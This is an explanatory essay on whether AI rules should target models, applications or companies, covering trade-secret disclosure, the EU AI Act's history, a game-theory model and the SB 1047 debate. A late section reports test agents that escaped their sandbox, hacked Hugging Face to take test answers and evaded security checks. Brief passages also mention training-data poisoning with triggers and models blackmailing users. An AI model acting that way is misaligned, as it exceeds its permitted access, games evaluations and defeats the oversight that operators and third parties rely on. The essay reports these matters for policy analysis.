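# Regulating whole AI models instead of their uses, and the duty to show regulators proprietary information

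## Models, applications and companies as targets of regulation

A rule about artificial intelligence (AI) can attach to an application, such as software that ranks job candidates, to the trained model the application runs on, or to the company that trained the model. Most early AI rules attached to applications. Since 2023 lawmakers, most prominently in the European Union, have also placed duties on the makers of general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and which other firms can build into many products. Some of these duties require a company to show regulators information it treats as a business secret, such as the origin of its training data or its source code.

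### How a developer makes a model

An AI model is a computer program that acquires its abilities from examples, whereas ordinary software follows instructions that programmers write by hand. The developer, the company that trains the model, starts with data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, the training sets behind leading models contain an immense number of examples from across the internet. Workers clean this data by deleting duplicates, filtering out harmful content and adjusting the balance between topics and sources.

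The developer must also choose an architecture, the structure of the model before training. Most leading models use some version of the transformer, a published design in which layers of simple computing units pass information along and a mechanism called attention picks out the parts of the input that matter most. Every connection between two units has a strength, stored as a number called a weight. Anyone who has the weights and the architecture can run the model.

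In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the model works through billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts its weights to reduce its mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that the chips perform in the process. The developer then tunes the model for its intended work, which is called post-training. It may train the model further on selected examples, such as radiological images, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or answers that a computer can check. Since early 2025, a growing share of the gains in capability has come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when someone uses them.

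A leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch. The term "frontier model" usually means one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, though each law sets its own criteria for which models qualify.

### One model inside many products

Few people use a bare model. Developers surround it with other software: a chat window, access to the web, filters that block harmful requests and answers. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is an application that combines several models with such components. (EU law calls an application an "AI system".)

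Other firms can also build applications, usually by connecting their own software to the model through an application programming interface (API), which sends inputs to the developer's servers and returns outputs, so the weights never leave the developer. Some developers instead release the weights for anyone to download, and cannot recall them afterwards. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, an early case for rules on the most capable models, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) pointed out that either kind of broad release can put one model into many unrelated applications, some possibly in safety-critical sectors.

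Larkfield, an invented developer, has a single general-purpose model. A software firm connects to the model through an API and sells employers a recruitment tool that ranks applicants. Another firm uses the same API for a note-taker that turns a conversation between doctor and patient into an entry in the hospital's records. Larkfield itself sells a coding agent, an application that writes, runs and corrects programs with little human supervision. The two software firms are downstream companies because they build products on someone else's model, and so are the employers and hospitals that use those products.

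If Larkfield's training has left the model with a tendency to invent facts, all three products will have that tendency. If the recruitment firm writes a careless instruction about gaps in a CV, only the recruitment tool is affected. The firm can rewrite its instruction in an afternoon, but it cannot look up what data Larkfield used or retrain the model.

### What a rule can attach to

Use-based regulation covers an application because of what it does. The EU AI Act, for example, classifies software for selecting job applicants as "high-risk". The recruitment tool is therefore high-risk whether it runs on Larkfield's model or a competitor's, but the coding agent is not high-risk in ordinary office use.

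Model-based regulation applies because of some property of the model, regardless of how anyone uses it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that the same EU Act has a separate class of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and presumes that a model belongs to it once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Act imposes extra duties for these models. If Larkfield's model is in this class, Larkfield owes those duties whether its customers use the model to rank applicants or transcribe consultations.

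Company-based regulation, which its advocates usually call entity-based, applies to firms that have certain characteristics. American financial law has long worked partly this way. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, note that financial institutions face different requirements depending on characteristics such as size. For AI, they sketch a rule that would apply once a company spends $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Such a rule could cover Larkfield's security practices and unreleased models as well as the one model it sells.

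The feature that triggers a rule can differ from what the rule regulates. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that a statute could use a property of a model to decide which companies it covers, and then regulate those companies' risky activities in general, including ones unrelated to that model. A law can also have more than one target. The EU Act has rules for uses and rules for models, and a firm like Larkfield, which trains a model and sells an application, can fall under both.

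### What developers keep to themselves

Rules on models and developers tend to require facts that only the developer has, and most developers publish few of them. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 developers on 100 questions about what they make public. The average score was about 41, compared with 37 in 2023, the index's first year, and 58 in 2024. The drop since 2024 somewhat overstates the decline in transparency, because the team tightened the criteria for several questions and added four companies, none of which scored above 32 (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). But some developers did stop disclosing some information. AI21 Labs, an otherwise fairly open firm, disclosed its training compute in 2024 (6 × 10^23 FLOP) but not in 2025.

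Training data and training compute are among the topics the companies disclose least about. Six of them, Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI, scored zero on basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture. IBM scored 95, which suggests that a developer can publish most of this information and stay in business. However, IBM sells mainly to other companies, and such developers tend to disclose more.

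The harm that disclosure could do depends on what is disclosed, and is greatest for weights. Analysts at RAND (2024), an American research organisation, call weights the "crown jewels" of an AI company because they are the product of all the money, data and research that went into training. To run the model, a thief who has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture. The analysts put the cost of computing power at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words, and the thief may be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. A rival could then avoid the cost of training, and an attacker could use the model without the developer's monitoring or restrictions.

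A model's architecture and training methods are easier to steal than its weights, but they don't give the thief a working model. Weights can fill terabytes, so a developer has some chance of noticing a copy being taken, whereas an engineer can memorize an architecture. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, compares what a thief gains in each case. Stolen weights let the thief use one model immediately, while a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to apply it. The study's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model by rewarding outputs that people prefer. Someone who had obtained this method before it was published would have had no model to run, but could have made each of their own later models much more usable.

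The study also reports that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the compute that language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. That is a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, per year. A rival that acquired a typical year's worth of such methods from others could therefore match their results with a little over a third of the compute it would otherwise need. This is an average over the whole field, and a single technique may save far more compute or almost none.

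A rival who learned the sources and mixture of the training data could copy the selection and skip the experiments behind it. Copyright holders could find out whether the data includes their works, which could expose developers to lawsuits. Anthropic settled one such case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion. There is also a security risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe attacks in which someone places malicious text in a model's training data so that the model misbehaves later, when a particular event triggers it. An attacker who knew which websites Larkfield collects data from would know where to put the text.

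Knowing how much compute was used to train a model does little to help an attacker. A rival can use the figure to roughly estimate how much the developer spent and, by comparing it with the model's performance, how efficient the developer's methods are.

Developers publish many internal test scores, but Wan and colleagues found that they often give too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, and that no company adequately discloses how far the test questions overlap with its training data. A summary score seems safe to release, but a log of the exact prompts that got past Larkfield's safeguards would work as instructions for misuse until Larkfield fixed the weakness.

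Rivals can already get at this proprietary information without going through a regulator. In distillation, a company trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one; the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 such examples. The think tank CNAS (2026) treats unauthorised foreign distillation, or "adversarial distillation", as a national security problem for the United States. In testimony to the US Senate, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) said Chinese companies could also obtain models, algorithmic secrets and training datasets through hacking and insiders, but warned against assuming that Chinese progress rests on theft alone. Disclosure to a regulator would add another route, and the added risk depends on what the regulator receives and how well it protects that information.

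### What counts as a trade secret

Companies often describe everything in the previous paragraphs as trade secrets. The legal term is narrower. Under Article 2 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), information is a trade secret if it meets three requirements:

- it is secret, in that people in the relevant field do not generally know it and cannot readily get it;
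- it has commercial value because it is secret;
- the person lawfully in control of it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, points out that the wording follows Article 39.2 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on the subject. The test is therefore familiar well beyond Europe.

Only some of Larkfield's information meets the directive's definition of a trade secret. The transformer architecture does not, because it is well known throughout the field. The web pages in the training data are public too, but the directive also protects information that is secret "as a body or in the precise configuration and assembly of its components", so Larkfield could claim the list of sources and their proportions. The weights qualify as long as Larkfield keeps them on guarded servers, but would stop qualifying if it offered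 them for download. An unflattering test result is more doubtful, because Larkfield would have to show that secrecy gives the result commercial value, not just that publication would embarrass the company.

A rival that independently discovers the information in a trade secret has acquired it lawfully, according to *EU rules on protecting trade secrets*, EUR-Lex's official summary of the directive. A patent would still protect the owner against such a rival. This difference matters in AI because many teams work on the same problems. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that some AI innovations give their owner an advantage for only weeks, while others may do so for years. The harm from a leak therefore shrinks as the secret ages, at a rate that is hard to predict.

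### Who receives the information

A law can require developers to disclose information to the public, to downstream companies or to regulators, and the EU AI Act requires all three. Who receives the information largely determines what a developer stands to lose.

Publication gives journalists, researchers, copyright holders and competitors access to the same information. It also permanently ends trade secret protection, because information that anyone can look up no longer meets the first requirement for that protection. If Larkfield had to publish its exact data mixture, no later court order could make the mixture secret again.

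Downstream companies need less information, all of it practical. The maker of the hospital note-taker has to know how the model handles drug names and accents, what its known failures are and when Larkfield plans to change it, but does not need the weights. Larkfield can share these practical details under a confidentiality agreement without losing trade secret protection, although a developer with thousands of customers would have to trust thousands of firms to keep them secret.

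Under regulator-only disclosure, companies give information to a public authority that must keep it confidential. Anderljung and colleagues argued in 2023 that authorities need this kind of insight into the development of frontier models to choose the right targets and design workable rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that companies sometimes have to withhold information to protect trade secrets, and that this makes the models harder for policymakers and independent researchers to study. Confidential disclosure can partly solve this problem, because officials can examine the data mixture or a log of failed safeguards while competitors cannot, but it does not help independent researchers. It also increases the number of people who know a company's secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that the risk of theft or leakage generally rises with the number of employees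 and contractors who work with a secret, and the same reasoning applies to officials.

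## Why rules for each use miss general-purpose models

### Rules that start from a product's purpose

Under European product-safety law, a manufacturer's duties depend on what its product is for. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, illustrate this with geotextiles, permeable synthetic fabrics that builders use to drain or reinforce ground. A manufacturer must follow one European standard if the fabric is for roads (EN 15382:2018) and another if it is for dams (EN 13361:2018). Consumer law is similar. A French court cancelled the sale of a pony that was two centimetres taller than advertised. Most buyers would not have minded, but this one had bought the pony for competitions, and it was too tall to enter them.

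The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021), the first draft of the AI Act, extended this approach to software. It defined "intended purpose" as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", as specified in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The rules that applied to a product therefore depended largely on how the company described it.

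Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) describe the Act's four groups of applications in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*. The Act bans a few practices outright, such as social scoring. High-risk applications carry most of the duties. A third group has to meet some transparency requirements, and everything else has no specific obligations. The 2021 list of high-risk uses included credit scoring, the dispatch of emergency services, predictions of reoffending and the examination of asylum claims.

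In the 2021 draft, a high-risk system's purpose also determined what its provider had to do. Training data had to suit the people the system was meant to be used on, accuracy had to be appropriate to the task, and testing did not have to go further than the purpose required. Boine and Rolnick point out that this limit on testing spared companies from disclosing trade secrets unnecessarily. For example, the maker of a CV-sorting program might only have to show that the program did not disadvantage protected groups. A rule for models without a specific purpose needs some other limit on what officials can ask to see.

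The 2021 draft works well for a company whose product has one known use. If Larkfield had built only a program for ranking job applicants, it would have known from the start which people the program would rank. Before selling the program, it could have collected suitable CVs, compared error rates for men and women, set a minimum accuracy and written all this up.

### A model that has no single purpose

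Larkfield in fact trained a general-purpose model, which one customer later turned into a recruitment tool and another into a medical note-taker. Larkfield could not have matched its training data to a particular country's job applicants, because it did not know during training that anyone would use the model to judge them. Boine and Rolnick conclude that a developer in this position cannot comply. There are too many possible uses to prepare for, and using separate data and methods for each would defeat the point of a general model.

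The developer also cannot always list what its model can do. OpenAI did not deliberately train GPT-4 to play chess, but the model could play it. Boine and Rolnick also cite researchers who used a language model to reproduce the scores of COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate the risk of reoffending. Predicting reoffending was on the EU's high-risk list, and a customer could use a general model for this without telling anyone.

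The recruitment firm has the opposite problem. It knows the purpose, so the high-risk duties fall on it, but Larkfield holds much of what it needs to fulfil them. The firm would have to know whether the training data represents its applicants and describe a model it did not build. It would probably also have to train the model further to make it accurate enough. Boine and Rolnick expected some downstream users to ignore the rules and others to avoid high-risk uses. They doubted that the schools, courts and emergency services that use many high-risk systems could afford to comply.

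They called the developer's position "impossible", which is a little strong. Larkfield could test its model on a sample of likely uses, and the recruitment firm could measure error rates among its own applicants without seeing any training data. But neither could meet all the requirements alone, and the draft gave Larkfield no reason to help. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, traced the difficulty to the 2008 framework for consumer products on which the Commission had modelled the Act. That framework had worked relatively well for tangible goods, but its division of duties made much less sense for AI services that one company supplies and others build on.

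### How the EU changed its target

In November 2021 the Council, where the governments of the member states negotiate, first proposed to address this gap by exempting the developer. General-purpose systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose", so putting one on the market would trigger no duties. Anyone who then put the system to a high-risk use would count as its provider. The recruitment firm would therefore have had all the duties of a provider, instead of Larkfield.

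In May 2022, under the French presidency, the Council reversed this. Developers whose systems might end up in high-risk uses would have to meet most of the high-risk requirements, unless their instructions explicitly excluded those uses. Boine and Rolnick expected developers to add such exclusions because the list of high-risk uses was short and specific. Larkfield could have done so with one sentence in its terms of use.

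The final position that the Council of the EU (2022) announced on 6 December 2022 postponed the problem. *A new approach to regulating AI* (2022), from the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, explains that the high-risk rules would not apply directly to general-purpose systems. A later implementing act (a form of secondary legislation) would specify how they should apply. ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released six days before the announcement, had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

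In June 2023, the European Parliament adopted a position on the AI Act that regulated foundation models themselves. Its text defined a foundation model as one "trained on broad data at scale", designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks, according to Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act proposals introduce new obligations for foundation models* (2023). A new Article 28b placed duties on the developers of these models. It did not cover companies that only used the models, as Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) noted, though other parts of the Act could still apply to them. According to Gstrein and colleagues, the Parliament reasoned that if developers had to identify risks, test their models and document them, they could deal with a problem such as language bias early in development, whatever the final application.

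In the negotiations that autumn, the Spanish presidency of the Council worked towards a graduated scheme with stricter rules for more powerful models. France, Germany and Italy objected. Their joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (18 November 2023), argued that "inherent risks lie in the application of AI systems" and not in the technology. American opponents of model-based rules share this view. The three governments proposed what they called mandatory self-regulation. Each developer would publish a model card summarising the model's size, intended use, limitations, bias studies and security tests, and a governance body could check the cards. There would be no sanctions at first. They could follow only if developers repeatedly broke a code of conduct and failed to correct the breaches.

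The paper also rejected an earlier idea for a two-tier system, which would have bound only the major providers, most of them American. The Decoder reported that the three governments feared this could reduce trust in smaller European providers. The law firm Taylor Wessing, in *AI Act at risk* (2023), attributed the governments' resistance to pressure from AI companies at home. Industry groups agreed with the governments, and CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, led 15 associations in a statement asking for rules on high-risk applications only.

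The Parliament still insisted that the law itself contain binding rules for models, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. Three days before the paper appeared, Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, had said that leaving the rules to later implementing acts might unblock the talks, but that "delegating is not the desired scenario". The Commission offered a compromise that kept the tiers and weakened the duties.

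The three governments' proposal fits poorly with their principle. If all the risk lay in applications, nobody would need security test results for the underlying model, yet the paper required them as part of the mandatory card. It also called for protecting models against abuse. In effect, the three governments accepted that developers must disclose facts about their models, but disagreed with the Parliament about enforcement and about heavier duties for the most powerful models.

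Negotiators reached a deal on the EU AI Act on 8 December 2023, after a 36-hour session. The final Act still sorts applications into risk groups, but it also places duties on developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for models that pose systemic risk. A developer can therefore have duties before anyone has chosen a use for its model. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025.

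The Act's rules for applications still depend on intended purpose, so companies can still try to avoid them by narrowing the purpose they state. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden* that some companies were already excluding high-risk uses in their acceptable-use policies to reduce their exposure. Such a clause can help Larkfield avoid the high-risk rules, but it doesn't affect the duties attached to the model.

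### Defects that every application inherits

Products built on one model share its defects, so one correction to the model can reach all of them. Boine and Rolnick cite a study in which ChatGPT, translating from languages with gender-neutral pronouns, tended to call doctors "he" and nurses "she". Larkfield could reduce such a bias once, by training the model further. Otherwise each downstream company has to discover the bias on its own, and some will never notice it.

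But a shared defect does more harm in some products than in others. A model's tendency to invent facts does little damage in a program that writes bedtime stories, whereas it caused trouble for lawyers who filed briefs citing court cases that a chatbot had made up. An application can also limit the harm from a defect, for instance by checking every citation against a database of judgments. Some harm comes from how people use the product. A recruiter may trust a score too much even when the model performs as well as its developer promised. Tests of Larkfield's model could reveal its tendency to invent facts, but an inspector would have to study the finished note-taker to find out how often a wrong dose reaches a patient's record.

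Misuse is hard to catch by reviewing a model's intended applications. Researchers once took a model built for drug discovery and had it propose 40,000 possible chemical weapons. Its training data was not faulty and its intended purpose was benign, so an assessment confined to that purpose would have passed it. Finding such a danger requires testing the model for abilities its developer does not advertise.

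### What downstream companies can see and repair

The recruitment firm can still run thousands of invented CVs through its tool, filter the answers or switch to another supplier. But it cannot find out why the model prefers certain applicants, and switching may not help if rival models were trained on similar data.

Requiring Larkfield to inform its customers would solve part of this problem, and the model card of November 2023 would have given them some of the information. But Larkfield would not have to repair a defect just because the card listed it. It may even prefer to leave the repair to its customers, particularly if the law already requires them to make their products safe.

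Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, examine this possibility with game theory. Their basic game has a developer and one downstream company, and treats safety as a single number. It runs as follows:

1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer's model, for the finished product, or for both.
2. The two companies agree how to divide the revenue.
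3. The developer builds the model to a safety level s₀.
4. The downstream company raises the product to a level s₁, which cannot be lower than s₀.
5. They share the revenue. If either company walks away, both get nothing.

Revenue is r × s₁, so safer products earn more. The developer receives a share δ of the revenue and pays c₀ × s₀² for its work on safety. The downstream company receives the rest and pays c₁ × (s₁ − s₀)². Each company's cost grows with the square of the improvement it makes, so each further improvement costs more than the last.

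Suppose that r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and that the companies split the revenue equally. Without regulation, the downstream company adds 0.25 to whatever level of safety it receives, because any further safety would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The developer also stops at 0.25, for the same reason. The product's safety reaches 0.50, and each company earns 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

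Now the regulator requires a safety level of 0.40 from the finished product, which is already at 0.50, and nothing from the model. The developer can skip safety work entirely. The downstream company then has to raise safety from 0 to 0.40 by itself, which costs 0.16. Its half of the revenue is 0.20, so it keeps 0.04 and stays in business. The developer collects 0.20 at no cost, which is more than the 0.1875 it earned before. The rule has therefore lowered the product's safety from 0.50 to 0.40.

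With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 for the product alone has this effect. Lower minimums change nothing, because the developer earns more by continuing as before. The same formulas give these results for other rules:

| Minimum safety required | Safety of the model | Safety of the product | Developer earns | Downstream company earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
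| Product 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Product 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Model 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Model 0.50 and product 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Under the last rule, both companies earn more than they would without regulation. They could not achieve this through an informal agreement, because once the developer had built its model to 0.50, the downstream company would earn more by stopping at 0.75, for a payoff of 0.31. The developer would foresee this and invest less. Laufer and colleagues call regulation a commitment device here, since it holds each company to a bargain that both would like to make. They suggest this may be why some companies openly ask to be regulated.

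A strict rule on the product alone also reaches a safety level of 1.00, so the game does not prove that use-based regulation must fail. But this rule leaves the downstream company with no profit, and any extra expense would drive it out of the market.

Laufer and colleagues prove that, with these cost curves, some weak rule on the product alone will lower safety whenever both companies get some of the revenue. In their worked example, where the companies bargain over the split, safety drops only from 0.50 to 0.49. The effect grows with the developer's share of the revenue. They find the same pattern in simulations of a second version, in which the companies also choose how well the product performs.

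The result depends on several assumptions. Customers pay for safety, so the companies provide some without being told to. If customers paid nothing for it, unregulated safety would be zero and no rule could lower it. The regulator can measure safety exactly, and everyone who stays in the market complies. There is only one developer, so the downstream company cannot switch to a more careful one. Most importantly, the downstream company can pay to fix what the developer leaves undone. If it could not repair a defect at any price, the developer would have to do so or lose its customer, and the effect would disappear. The game therefore applies to problems like misheard drug names, which the maker of the note-taker can catch with extra checks. It does not support regulating models because of defects that only Larkfield can repair. Nobody has yet measured whether real developers cut back on safety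 in this way.

### Harm before anyone has a product

AI models can also cause harm outside any application. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. According to OpenAI (2026), the test measured how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses, and the company had deliberately switched off safeguards that it uses in its public products. The models searched for the answers to the test and took them from Hugging Face's database.

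The Hugging Face breach involved two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. The prototype, which OpenAI never intended to release, was mainly responsible for the intrusion, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). It had no customers and was not part of any product, so a regulator who waited for a high-risk application would have had nothing to examine, even after the break-in at another company.

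A lawmaker could treat dangerous tests of AI models as a regulated use, much as laboratories need permission to work with certain pathogens. But the rule would have to define which tests are dangerous, and because that depends largely on what the model can do, the definition would have to be based on the model's properties.

The incident gives weaker support to the EU's kind of model-based regulation. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the Act's duties to secure a systemic-risk model and report serious incidents begin when the developer places that model on the market, which OpenAI never did with the prototype. Much of what went wrong also had more to do with the company than the model. OpenAI chose to test without its usual safeguards, its isolation failed, and by its own account it could have prevented the breach had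 it acted on earlier signals. An inspector would have learned little about these failures from even a perfect description of the prototype's weights.

Outsiders learned the details because OpenAI decided to share them. It published a report in August and asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to do their own analysis. They found that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both OpenAI and Hugging Face but had made less effort to avoid humans. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had limited their assignment to events between 7 and 13 July, but the warning signs that Axios described began weeks before the breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, has since called for a law that would make companies publish records of what their engineers asked agents to do and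 what the agents did.

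## The case for regulating uses, and the proposal to regulate companies

### Hammers, word processors and existing law

France, Germany and Italy based their paper on the principle that risk lies in how AI is applied. That principle lost in the EU negotiations but has influential defenders in the United States. One is Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups and would benefit from lighter duties on them. Perault (2025) compared AI to a hammer in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, written for the firm. When somebody commits an assault with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker, not the toolmaker. American lawmakers treated the internet similarly, putting no duties on the protocols that carry data, web pages and email but still requiring websites and users to obey the law. Fraud and discrimination are illegal whether or not the offender uses AI,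 so Perault would start by enforcing existing law, for instance by giving prosecutors technical training.

In a guide to liability rules, a16z calls regulating development a "bank shot", meaning an indirect way to reach a target. The firm argues that a state that wants less fraud gains much more by prosecuting fraudsters than by making everyone who builds a tool that might help them assess that risk in writing. Perault adds that large companies can put dozens of lawyers on such paperwork and start-ups cannot, so the rules would leave consumers with fewer developers to choose from.

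Jeremy Howard, who runs the AI research lab Answer.AI and wrote widely used open-source AI software, has applied similar reasoning to liability. In *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024), a personal comment on a California bill, he compared a model to a word processor or a web browser, whose maker cannot rule out every harmful use. If the law held the makers of such tools liable for harmful uses, he argued, only big companies with well-funded legal teams could afford to make them.

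The hammer comparison leaves out the duties toolmakers have. If the head flies off in normal use, the manufacturer is responsible, and a model that invents facts has a roughly similar defect. Unlike a hammer, an AI agent can also do things its user never asked for. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if a model blackmails or defrauds its own user, a rule about the user's conduct makes little sense. No one could have blamed a customer for the Hugging Face breach, either. Prosecution also comes after the harm, which is too late in a case like a mass poisoning.

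A witness told Canada's parliament that some risks "irreducibly, come from the model", and compared regulating a general-purpose model one use at a time to whac-a-mole, according to testimony reproduced on openparliament.ca. He limited this claim to the more extreme risks. Perault's argument holds up well for ordinary fraud.

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) no longer opposes every rule for models. Its roadmap for federal legislation starts with punishing harmful uses but also calls for a national standard for model transparency. In a separate paper on Congress and the states, a16z argues that the federal government should make any laws about how models are designed and perform, because it worries that start-ups would otherwise have to follow a different law in every state. This could happen, since Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, counted more than 1,200 AI bills in state legislatures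 in 2025, of which almost 150 became law.

### Harm that depends on context

Alex Engler, a fellow at the Brookings Institution think tank, wrote *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move* (2022) in response to the Council's 2022 plan to put high-risk requirements on developers. Engler argued that a developer can improve a model in general but cannot guarantee that it will be accurate and fair in every use, from searching legal documents to grading essays. The developer also cannot settle whether a school should let software grade essays at all. Rules for the model would also cover trivial products, such as an image generator that someone has adapted to recommend clothes.

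Engler's solution was to require anyone who sold a general-purpose model for a high-risk use to give the customer the model itself, along with documentation of its data and training. The customer could then test the model without limit, remove parts of it or alter it. Much of this is impossible through an API, and extensive testing is expensive because developers charge by the amount of data. A customer that had the model could also take full responsibility for the product, and regulators would have only one company to deal with.

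Under this plan Larkfield would have to hand its weights to the recruitment firm, the maker of the hospital note-taker and every other customer in a high-risk field. A use-based rule can therefore expose far more of a developer's secrets than confidential disclosure to one authority would. Engler expected developers to object, because an API lets them keep charging customers and keep control of their intellectual property, but he did not think these reasons were good enough when jobs or medical care were at stake.

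He acknowledged that his plan does nothing about people who misuse a model to make fake pornography, harass others or spread disinformation. It would probably make these problems slightly worse by putting more copies into circulation. He thought that no rule for models could prevent them. That is too pessimistic about models behind an API, because their developer can refuse requests and block accounts, but it is close to the truth for models that anyone can download and retrain.

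A commentary in Fortune (2026) makes the argument from context against testing models before release. It says regulators would have to anticipate every harmful task, tool and setting, including tools that nobody has invented yet, and it proposes continuous evaluation in real use instead. This is a good objection to a one-off certificate, but a weaker one to duties on developers, who can keep testing and reporting after release. Some dangers also depend little on context. If Larkfield's model can help someone make a nerve agent, it can probably do so through the coding agent as well as through a bare API.

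### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, a 2024 bill by the Californian state senator Scott Wiener, would have covered models that needed more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the EU's figure. An amendment limited it to models whose training compute cost at least $100 million. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, it would also have covered modified versions on which another company had spent at least $10 million.

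The bill addressed "critical harms", which Ball and Ramakrishnan summarise as certain outcomes that cause mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Developers would have had to submit plans for testing and reducing the risk of such harms, and to take reasonable care to avoid them. If a developer broke these duties and a critical harm followed, the attorney general could have sought damages. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) noted that developers would also have had to be able to shut down the models they directly controlled. A new state Board of Frontier Models would have overseen the field.

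Andreessen Horowitz lobbied against the bill, predicting in a letter to Wiener that it would hinder investment and weaken America's lead in AI. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist whose start-up World Labs had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024), argued that no developer could predict every use of its model. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in an open letter that her objection did not match his understanding of the bill. He had a point, because the bill required reasonable care, which is a lower standard than a guarantee. The $100 million threshold also largely answers the complaint about start-ups, since a company that can spend that much on training one model can also afford legal advice.

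Small companies could still have suffered indirectly, by losing access to powerful models that they can download. This was Howard's main concern in *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024). He separates release, which means giving someone a model's weights and code, from deployment, which means running the model in a system that affects something. By themselves, he argues, the weights (for Meta's Llama 3 70B they begin 0.0005, 0.0005, 0.0004) cause no harm. His argument has four steps:

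1. Anyone who has the weights can copy them and pass them on.
2. Anyone who has a copy can cheaply retrain it to behave differently.
3. A developer therefore cannot show, before release, that a downloadable model will stay safe.
4. A law that demands such proof in effect bans the release of every model it covers.

Howard illustrates the second step with the Chinese model Qwen 2 72B, whose answers repeated its government's position on Taiwan and denied that there were detention camps in Xinjiang. Other developers retrained it for about 0.03% of the original training time. The new version, Dolphin, gave answers that described Taiwan as a sovereign state with a disputed status and described mass internment in Xinjiang. Under the terms that Wiener was then proposing, the original developer would have stayed responsible for a modified model unless the modification used more than 25% of the original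 compute, which is far more than Dolphin's retraining used.

Howard wanted the bill to cover deployed systems but not the release of models. His proposal was less use-based than it sounds. He would have kept a compute threshold, applied to the total for all the models in a system, and would have covered deployment inside the developer's own company. He also counted a model as deployed during training if its inputs and outputs were connected to outside systems. Such a rule might well have applied to OpenAI's prototype. After publishing the essay, Howard learned from legislative committee staff that the bill's definition of AI had always been meant to cover systems.

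Yoshua Bengio (2024), a computer scientist who supported the bill, drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts. He argued that the time to act is before release, because nobody can recall a released model and terms of use do not stop criminals. He also pointed out that the shutdown duty exempted models outside the developer's control so that open-source developers could comply. Howard accepted that people could strip the safeguards from open-source software and that his rule could only make some behaviour illegal.

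So the two men disagree little about the technology and mainly about whether the benefits of open models are worth the misuse. Howard believes that outside experts need the weights to study models properly, and that without open models a few large companies would hold all the power. Bengio called open release a complex issue and wanted a democratic process to decide how much risk is acceptable. But that decision can only be made at the point of release, and a rule that covers only deployment would leave it to each developer.

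Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether the system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

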